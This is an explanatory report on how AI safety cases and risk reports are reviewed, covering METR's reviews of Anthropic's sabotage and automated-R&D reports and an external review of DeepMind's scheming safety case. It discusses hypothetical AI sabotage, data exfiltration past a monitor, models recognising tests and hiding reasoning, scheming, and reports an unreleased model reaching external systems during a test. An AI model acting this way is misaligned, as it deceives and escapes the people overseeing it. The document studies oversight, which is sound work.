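# Review processes for checking the safety design of advanced AI systems

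## What is reviewed, and three ways of reviewing it

Companies that build advanced AI systems write plans for keeping those systems from causing serious harm and explain why they think the plans will work. Other people then check the plans for errors. These reviewers may be a few appointed specialists, outsiders given access to confidential material, or anyone who reads a published document. Cryptographers, engineers and mathematicians have used versions of all three kinds of review for decades. In AI the practice is only a few years old, and nobody has yet established which kind of review finds which errors.

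### From a safety design to a document

A safety design is a developer's plan for training, testing, limiting and monitoring an AI system so that it does not cause serious harm. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, outlines a real one. Under this plan, staff keep the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. Once the model is in use inside the company, they test its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) and monitor its behaviour closely. The company adds further protections against misuse when it releases the model to the public, and the plan includes a procedure for incidents.

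A developer can write a safety case to show that its safety measures are enough, which a list of the measures does not do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary chatbot, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in the model's abilities, and the developer must write a new case once the model has used up that margin. The burden of proof is on the developer, because reviewers presume the system is unsafe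 until the argument convinces them. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, and then someone else, such as a board or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead.

Two kinds of document are easy to confuse with a safety case. One is a company-wide framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how a developer assesses and reduces risk across all the models that Californian and European law cover. A safety case concerns one system, and Buhl and colleagues point out that it has to justify the framework as well as confirm that the developer followed it. The other is a risk report, a developer's written assessment of the risks of its models, which is looser in form than a safety case. Most of what outside reviewers such as the evaluator METR have reviewed so far is closer to a risk report.

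### Where a flaw can sit

Suppose a company wants its new coding model to work unattended on its internal network for six months, and claims that the model will cause no serious harm there. The company argues that the harm to worry about is the model sending confidential files out of the network. All outgoing traffic passes through an automatic monitor that detects attempts to send files out, it says, so no attempt will succeed. Its evidence is a network diagram and a test in which employees tried 200 times to smuggle a file out and the monitor flagged every attempt.

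A flaw here means an error in the design, its evidence or its argument that would change the safety conclusion or weaken its support. This small case could contain at least four flaws.

The model might do serious damage without sending anything anywhere, for instance by writing a hidden weakness into software that the company sells. Because the document leaves out this hazard, its conclusion could be wrong even if every other statement in it is true.

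An old server might have a second internet connection that the diagram omits. The assumption that all outgoing traffic passes through the monitor would then be false, and even good test results would cover only the traffic that does pass through it.

The monitor's perfect score on the 200 test attempts does not firmly rule out a miss rate of 1.5%. If the monitor misses a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will flag all 200 with probability (1 − *p*)^200, which is still about 5% at *p* = 1.5%. At that miss rate, a model that tried 100 times would get at least one file out with probability 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. The real risk could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the employees' attempts were as clever as the model's would be.

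Last, the monitor flags attempts but does not block them, so if somebody reads the alerts the next morning, the file has already gone. "No attempt will succeed" does not follow from "flags every attempt", and better testing of the monitor would not fix that. Real documents have similar gaps. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety-case template for this kind of gap. The template claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. A reviewer of such a case has no stated inference to check and must guess which one the developer had in mind.

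These flaws call for different reviewers. A careful outsider could notice the missing hazard or the faulty inference from the text alone, unless the company has cut the relevant passage. Finding the second internet connection takes someone who can inspect the network or has worked on it. A reviewer needs to see the 200 attempts to judge the test properly. The choice of reviewers and what they are allowed to see therefore limit which flaws they can find.

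### Who may look, and what they may see

In a small expert panel, a few appointed specialists examine a design for a limited time and give a joint verdict. In a restricted review, outsiders examine non-public material under confidentiality terms. Open community review means publishing the design so anyone can look for errors and report them publicly.

These definitions overlap because who may review and what reviewers may see are separate questions. A panel review is limited to a few chosen people, who might see a public summary or the full test records. A restricted review mostly limits what reviewers may see, and could in principle admit five people or five hundred. Only open review settles both questions, since a document that anyone may read is public. The distinction matters when a review fails. Adding reviewers will not help if the flaw was in a file that none of them could open. Reviewers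 who all share the same mistaken picture of the system may still miss the flaw, however many more files they are given.

The table lists what one might reasonably expect of each format before seeing any results. Some of these expectations may be wrong.

| Format | Expertise | Coverage | Incentives | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small expert panel | High, in the fields the organiser thought to invite | Narrow: few people and little time, mostly spent on the main document | Reputation, perhaps a fee; pressure to agree on one verdict | A shared blind spot: an assumption or gap common to all members |
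| Restricted review | High, with time to learn how the system works | Deep where the developer grants access, absent elsewhere | Often dependent on the developer for payment or future access | The flaw lies outside the agreed scope, or confidentiality keeps the finding from people who could use it |
| Open community review | Unpredictable, from none to the best available | Potentially wide, but only over published material; readers choose the parts that interest them | Public credit for a discovery; no duty to look | Everyone supposes that somebody else has checked |

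"Coverage" here means the share of the design, its assumptions and its evidence that at least one competent reviewer examines. This is a stricter measure than counting downloads, because a thousand people may read the summary without any of them reading the appendix on test methods.

The expectations about access, at least, have some support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products. It argues that such information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results, and it recommends auditing with deep access to non-public material. It also reports that auditors currently get such access through individually negotiated contracts. The public seldom sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing,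 scope and publication of the assessment. A reviewer who can examine the test records therefore tends to work under constraints that an outside reader of a public document does not face.

Actual reviews mix these formats. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some of its staff and systems. These evaluators are small teams of specialists with restricted access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo was to have six evaluators inside the company for four months. Apollo's head of research publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.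 Whoever is right, six capable people with four months can still cover a design poorly if they may see only a small part of it.

An open review can also resemble a panel. Suppose a few researchers who know one another read a public safety document, divide up the chapters and post a joint critique. Nobody appointed them and they have no privileged access, so this is formally open review, but the number of people and the likelihood of a shared blind spot are similar to a panel's. Publication after a restricted review blurs the categories further. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a version with confidential material removed. Outside readers could then check only the reasoning that appears in the public version.

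### From review boards to safety cases

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) proposed research review boards like those that vet medical experiments. A team of AI experts trained in the ethical questions would examine each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more. If the research might lead to AGI, the board could supervise it, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely. Yampolskiy and Fox took encouragement from university review boards, which in their view had managed to regulate experiments since the 1970s despite limited formal powers, and from the safety rules that biologists drew up for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference.

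The board is a small expert panel, but it sorts proposals and grants permission rather than looking for mistakes in a finished safety plan, which is the kind of review discussed here. Yampolskiy and Fox also saw a need for technical checking. They suggested that trained safety engineers vet the questions people put to a confined AI, but conceded that this offered no guarantee against a system cleverer than the engineers.

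Proposals still followed the medical and biological model in 2019, when Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* based its design on the biosafety committees that oversee hazardous laboratory work, with features from the committees for human and animal research. By 2023 attention had moved from research proposals to finished models. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports on a questionnaire sent to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that AGI developers should have third parties audit their models. This result does not show how those audits should be done.

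Safety cases came to AI from other safety-critical industries. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 and other industries adopted them later. Buhl and colleagues link their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following design rules made developers think hard enough about their own systems. In 2024 researchers began writing safety cases for advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies.

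Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in the older tradition, object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at the moment of release, whereas a safety case in aviation or nuclear power starts with the design and is maintained until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. They also warn of "paper safety", engineers' term for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Reviewers who arrive just before release can still find a flaw from early in training, but by then it is expensive to act on.

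In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A month before, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models grow more capable.

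According to 卜's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the safety case for a training run writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies may read the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to verify them. OpenAI has therefore combined an internal panel with an element of restricted review. The individual veto should make it harder for the leaders to approve a run just because most of them agree, since one doubtful member can stop it. It does less to correct shared blind spots, because the dissenter and the leaders all work for the same company. 卜 also describes a commitment to publish different material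 later, namely the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents.

### Why a count of flaws is not a detection rate

Counting the flaws that each format finds in real safety designs does not show which format is better, because nobody knows how many flaws those designs contain. Suppose a panel finds six flaws in one design and open readers find nine in another. If the first design contained eight flaws and the second thirty, the panel found 75% and the open readers 30%, so the panel's review was better even though it found fewer flaws.

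Giving the same design to two groups helps somewhat in estimating how many flaws it has. Suppose one group finds eight flaws and the other finds six, including four of the first group's eight. If the groups work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, one may guess that the second group found half of all the flaws, which puts the total at 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. But there could be ten more flaws that neither group could have noticed, because both believed the same wrong thing about the system or neither could see the relevant records. The true total would then be 22, and the estimate would still be 12. The method can't count flaws hidden by a shared blind spot, which are the flaws it would be most useful to count.

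Reviewers' mistakes also can't be left for accidents to reveal. A system a thousand times more dangerous than the one-in-ten-million objective allows would still go 10,000 years, on average, between disasters, so a decade without one after approval is almost no evidence that the reviewers were right. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce, although most practitioners believe in them. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model and the software around it. A later failure may then have nothing to do with the version the reviewers saw.

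Counting flaws also treats them all as equally serious. One unmonitored internet connection matters more than twenty unclear definitions, but a format that rewards people for each finding will tend to produce the definitions. To calculate what share of the flaws a review found, researchers need to know the total. They can get an exact total by planting known errors in a document, or an approximate one by using old designs whose faults have since come to light. Both methods usually use documents other than AI safety designs, and planted errors include only those that somebody already knew how to think of.

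## Confidential outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports

Most of the direct evidence on restricted review in AI comes from one reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and one developer, Anthropic. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, each after reading material that Anthropic kept from the public.

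In its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR sorted its objections by kind and severity. An objection about "analytical rigor" means that the reasoning does not support the claim. One about "adequacy of information" means that Anthropic presented the evidence unclearly or left out something it could easily have supplied. METR used its own judgment to grade each issue as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would overturn it.

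### The pilot report of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Much of the argument relied on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

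According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team began work on 20 August and commented on the version it received on 26 October. Anthropic gave the team the uncut draft, sample data from earlier tests, and its internal evidence that Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report in parallel, and METR received a draft of that review.

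METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. This led to the clearest case so far of a restricted review exposing an error that no outside reader could have found. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked into it further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

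Anthropic discovered this error in its own answer after METR asked a pointed question; METR did not find it by going through training records. This approach works only if the developer looks honestly and reports even unwelcome findings. As a safeguard, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose beliefs did not substantially contradict the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into one model than another.

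An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The total fell by eleven, but Anthropic may have fixed more than that, because some of the published issues were new. Ten of the twelve published issues concern reasoning. The most important involves evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to recognise tests without ever writing so in its chain of thought, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

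### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through review much faster. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and returned a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR finished an updated review a day later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* records that the reviewers saw the five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its reviews of both versions, so anyone can see what Anthropic changed after METR objected.

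The review of the February text lists 8 significant issues, all concerning reasoning, and 15 minor ones. Anthropic's revision removed two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. Both of the significant issues it removed could be fixed by rewriting the text. One was METR's complaint that Anthropic traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training might also produce it. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

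Most of the remaining objections called for new evidence. In the March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers still held that Anthropic had not analysed in depth how evaluation awareness affected its test results. They also still found very little evidence that would put an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR had raised both matters about four months earlier in the pilot review, where it graded evaluation awareness as a significant issue and recommended that Anthropic develop ways to set upper bounds on the abilities of future models. Anthropic's next report still had both weaknesses, perhaps because the experiments are hard to do, especially on a stronger model.

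Having reviewed Anthropic's pilot report helped METR notice that an assumption was missing from the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had stated in the pilot report that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. METR graded the omission significant, and the revised Opus 4.6 report still left the assumption out.

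Access also led METR to withdraw objections. Anthropic's private answers resolved three issues completely and reduced a fourth from significant to minor. In one case, METR had complained that Anthropic dismissed a test result as unreliable without giving the score, and it dropped the complaint after Anthropic privately told it the score was low. Anthropic also told METR that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than the report said. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

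Some of METR's findings could have been made from public documents alone. In its public risk report, Anthropic based its judgment that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The report said that none of them believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement within three months. METR compared this with the system card, the public document in which Anthropic describes its tests of a model, and found that three employees had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was unsure how much pressure the follow-up had put on them, and said that the report's wording somewhat overstated the result.

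METR reported that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. An equally skilled outsider could therefore probably have raised many of the same objections, but would not have received the private answers that settled some of them. Here too, the reviewer agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

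### A conclusion accepted on other evidence

In its most critical review, published in May 2026, METR examined a section of the broader risk report that Anthropic had released in February. The section covered the danger that a model might automate research and development in some field and so cause a catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. For this review, METR had access to non-public material from Anthropic and some information from an earlier review.

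Much of METR's criticism concerned an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they are right. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results.

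Such a survey can rule out very little. The one in the sabotage report had 16 respondents. If 17% of all the relevant staff would say yes to some question, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance (0.83^16) of containing no yes at all. If one person leaves the question blank, the sample shrinks to 15, and the share that gives the same 5% chance rises to about 18%. Counting the blank as a no therefore hardly affects the calculation. The error matters more as a sign of how carefully the survey was summarized, since in a group this small the person who did not answer could be the one who had seen the model do something remarkable. Catching the error requires comparing the summary with the individual answers.

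METR's other, more fundamental criticism of the reasoning was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Even if every employee correctly says that a model cannot replace a researcher, the model may still let each researcher do far more work. A careful reader could notice that this hazard was missing from the text alone.

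METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because, after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own tests indicated that the model was incapable of research in key domains, and there were no public reports of it automating any. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, which measured the relevant abilities, because it might only mean that nobody had tried hard enough or told the public. Since both kinds of evidence came after release, an official deciding in advance whether to release the model would have had only Anthropic's inadequate argument.

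METR agreed with the report's conclusion but rejected the support for it, so it would be misleading to count this review simply as another agreement. The next model would not have come with the same months of public experience. Anthropic made revisions, but METR's updated review still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

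### What the public version of the August 2026 report left out

By August, Anthropic's next risk report had shifted its focus from whether AI could fully replace researchers to how much it was already speeding up the company's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, according to the public version, Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

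Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR examined the private figures and found that one leading indicator pointed to research running 1.97 times as fast. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is compatible with 1.97, but gave readers no reason to prefer that number to 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was, which only someone with both versions could see.

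In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which weakened the report's reassurance about how far away the danger was. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly three months after the public report, so the report's first readers did not have this finding.

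This review grew out of a much larger project, which METR published the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks, and accepted no payment from the company. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

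Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that internal scores from unreleased models made it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. One could still have argued this from the public models alone. METR estimated that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

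Access did not remove the uncertainty, however. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Brinsa notes that they were not unanimous. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the conclusion did not simply confirm the reviewers' expectations.

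METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second group of reviewers with different assumptions would have been most useful for this evidence, but the redactions prevented the public from checking it. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

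Other parts of the August report received much less attention. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the acceleration team had. The depth of review can thus vary within one risk report, from months of investigation to a single careful reading.

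### The classifier gap

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a failure that METR's earlier reviews had not revealed. For eleven months, there had been a gap in the company's classifiers, automatic filters meant to detect dangerous requests or answers. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. After finding it, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

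So the developer, not an outside reviewer, told the public about the gap. METR would have had little chance of finding it in the reviews it had published by then. The pilot report expressly excluded the danger of a model helping novices make biological weapons. The Opus 4.6 report dealt with sabotage by the model, and METR's May review covered only the section on automated research. More careful reading or more reviewers would not have uncovered a fault in a safeguard against a different danger.

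This is a criticism of what the reviews covered more than of the reviewers' skill. Even if the reviewers had seen the chemical and biological section, they might have missed the gap with only a written description of the classifiers. They would have needed records showing when and where the filters actually ran. Without those records, an item on METR's checklist might have helped, such as "the classifiers covered all the relevant traffic throughout the period". A similar question had prompted Anthropic to correct itself about the chain of thought, but it is uncertain whether this would have worked again.

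Employees are better placed than outsiders to spot false statements about their company's systems, provided they get to read them. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic in 2025 to make the checklist answers accessible to employees. A company could go further and circulate the whole unredacted report. If 200 employees can read it, one may well run the classifiers and know that a sentence about them is wrong. But that person still has to read the relevant page, notice the error and feel free to report it. Circulation helps less when nobody in the company knows about a flaw such as the filter gap, which lasted eleven months.

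Someone other than Anthropic's management could also ask for a wider review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to give people without a financial stake a say in running Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It did not do so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time at the latest. Such a request could be valuable if it sent reviewers to a section that nobody outside Anthropic had examined closely.

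### One reviewer and one company

In each of these reviews where METR gave a verdict on catastrophic risk, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. The reviews don't show whether Anthropic was right every time or whether METR and Anthropic share assumptions that would keep either of them from noticing a serious mistake.

The overlap between METR's findings and those of the Alignment Stress-Testing team cannot be used to estimate the total number of flaws, because the two groups did not work independently. METR received drafts of the internal reviews of both sabotage reports during its own review. If both groups raised the same objection, METR may have found it independently or read it in the draft.

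The kinds of flaws found also reflect the material the reviewers worked from. Of the 35 significant and minor issues in the published pilot review and the first Opus 4.6 review, 30 concern reasoning. METR worked mainly from documents and the company's answers to questions, and reviewers who read arguments will mostly find faults in arguments. The count therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's reasoning was poor or that its facts were nearly all correct. The two clearest factual errors, about training pressure and the missing survey answer, came up when someone checked the basis for a written statement. More checks of that kind might have revealed more errors.

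Anthropic may not be typical of AI developers. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but this series of reviews, which covers successive versions of the same report, concerns only Anthropic. A developer that lets a reviewer publish two dozen objections to its safety argument is probably more cooperative than most, and METR's method of asking questions and trusting the answers would work much less well if a developer wanted to mislead it.

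Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If two of those organisations examined the same section of a risk report and wrote down their findings before comparing them, the overlap would give a rough first estimate of how much each one misses.

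## Public review of AI safety designs

Outside readers of Anthropic's risk reports, except METR's staff and a few others, have had only the public versions. Reviewers of the safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro also had only the public version. The most detailed public review of that safety case is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026).

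DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, the ability to learn and use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it did not meet this requirement. If scheming can cause severe harm only when a model has both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause such harm by scheming. That inference is valid, so a critic has to show that the harm does not require both abilities, or that the tests do not show either to be missing.

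### Four person-months on one safety case

Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team used only public material.

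The team first studied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety arguments. Each member then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, they then worked out what the case covered, modelled the system and brainstormed ways it could cause harm. Two members each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case), then criticised each other's findings. Others checked the works DeepMind had cited and weighed the test results. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion, rather than arguments that harm will occur.

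The published list contains 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already raised 10 of them in its own paper. It had acknowledged, for example, that an AI might act too fast for its overseers and that the tests might underestimate what the model could do. For those 10, the reviewers complained that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

### The main flaws

DeepMind had not defined its safety claim precisely. In the diagram of its argument, it claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text covered only harm through scheming. "The model" could mean the language model alone or the language model with its tools, memory and monitors. The team drew a system with eleven components and found that DeepMind's tests covered one of them. "Internal deployment" could mean use inside DeepMind or across all of Google, which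 has about 185,000 employees and controls Android and Chrome. DeepMind also set no threshold for severe harm, so the team defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

DeepMind based its high bar for stealth on an analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. Barrett and colleagues looked for counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both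 cases ordinary controls let a single bad change through, so no one had to hide anything for the damage to occur.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below the team's own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about deliberate harm, and a company may watch for sabotage in ways it does not watch for mistakes. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update as CrowdStrike's engineers and pass it off as a mistake, so the CrowdStrike example still undermines the claim that only an exceptionally stealthy agent could get past normal oversight. The team also mentions a case at the French bank Société Générale, which is closer to scheming because a trader deliberately concealed huge bets.

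Some of the routes to harm that the team considered don't require the AI to scheme. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to live systems, a reviewer approves its plausible-looking change, and the new settings later bring down Google Cloud for hospitals and airlines. The team judged this scenario moderately plausible without further safeguards. Whether it counts against the safety case depends on whether DeepMind meant the broad claim in the diagram or the narrower one in the text.

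The team found other flaws by checking DeepMind's references. DeepMind cited two works as "expert consensus" that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also describes alignment failures that don't require it. DeepMind gave "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for its claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The team found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph drawing the analogy with employees. Anyone could have checked this, but most readers won't have the patience to do so for a document they have no duty to review.

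The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, and in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The team counted these as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, the team thought two gave real support to DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

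To weigh such results, the team asked how much more likely they would be if the claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose a model without dangerous situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model that has it in a form the tests don't measure would fail 60% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so someone who was 50% confident that it was missing should become only about 61% confident. The team declined to publish its own numbers because they would have been too subjective. Instead, it reported moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the behaviours tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

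### What the first reading caught

The reviewers' pooled notes from their first reading contained many of the points they later developed, and they could already see that the safety case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance identified more of the problems immediately. Barrett and colleagues give no figures for this, and all six reviewers had just studied how to criticise a safety case, so it is hard to say how an unprepared reader would have done.

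At the end of the project, the team reread its first notes and found four significant doubts that the structured work had left undeveloped. DeepMind had asked whether the model was able to scheme but not how inclined it was to. It had treated the ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively. Finally, DeepMind called its argument one about inability but relied partly on human oversight, which belongs instead to an argument that safeguards would contain the model whatever it could do.

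The later weeks produced work that a quick reading could not, such as the analysis of the eleven tests and the check on DeepMind's sources. But once people had their assignments, they could easily neglect a good point outside them. Returning to the first list halfway through would have taken little effort. The team also says that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early, on grounds it found near the start, and asked for the missing documents. Instead it spent time building its own system model and risk analysis.

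### What the team could not judge

Several of these objections are about missing material, and outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepMind never wrote it or kept it private. The team expected a hazard log, numerical targets for reducing risk and an estimate of the remaining risk, but the paper came with none of them. The team also couldn't establish who would use the model, what its human overseers did or how quickly they could intervene. It couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision on releasing Gemini 2.5 or meant it as a research exercise.

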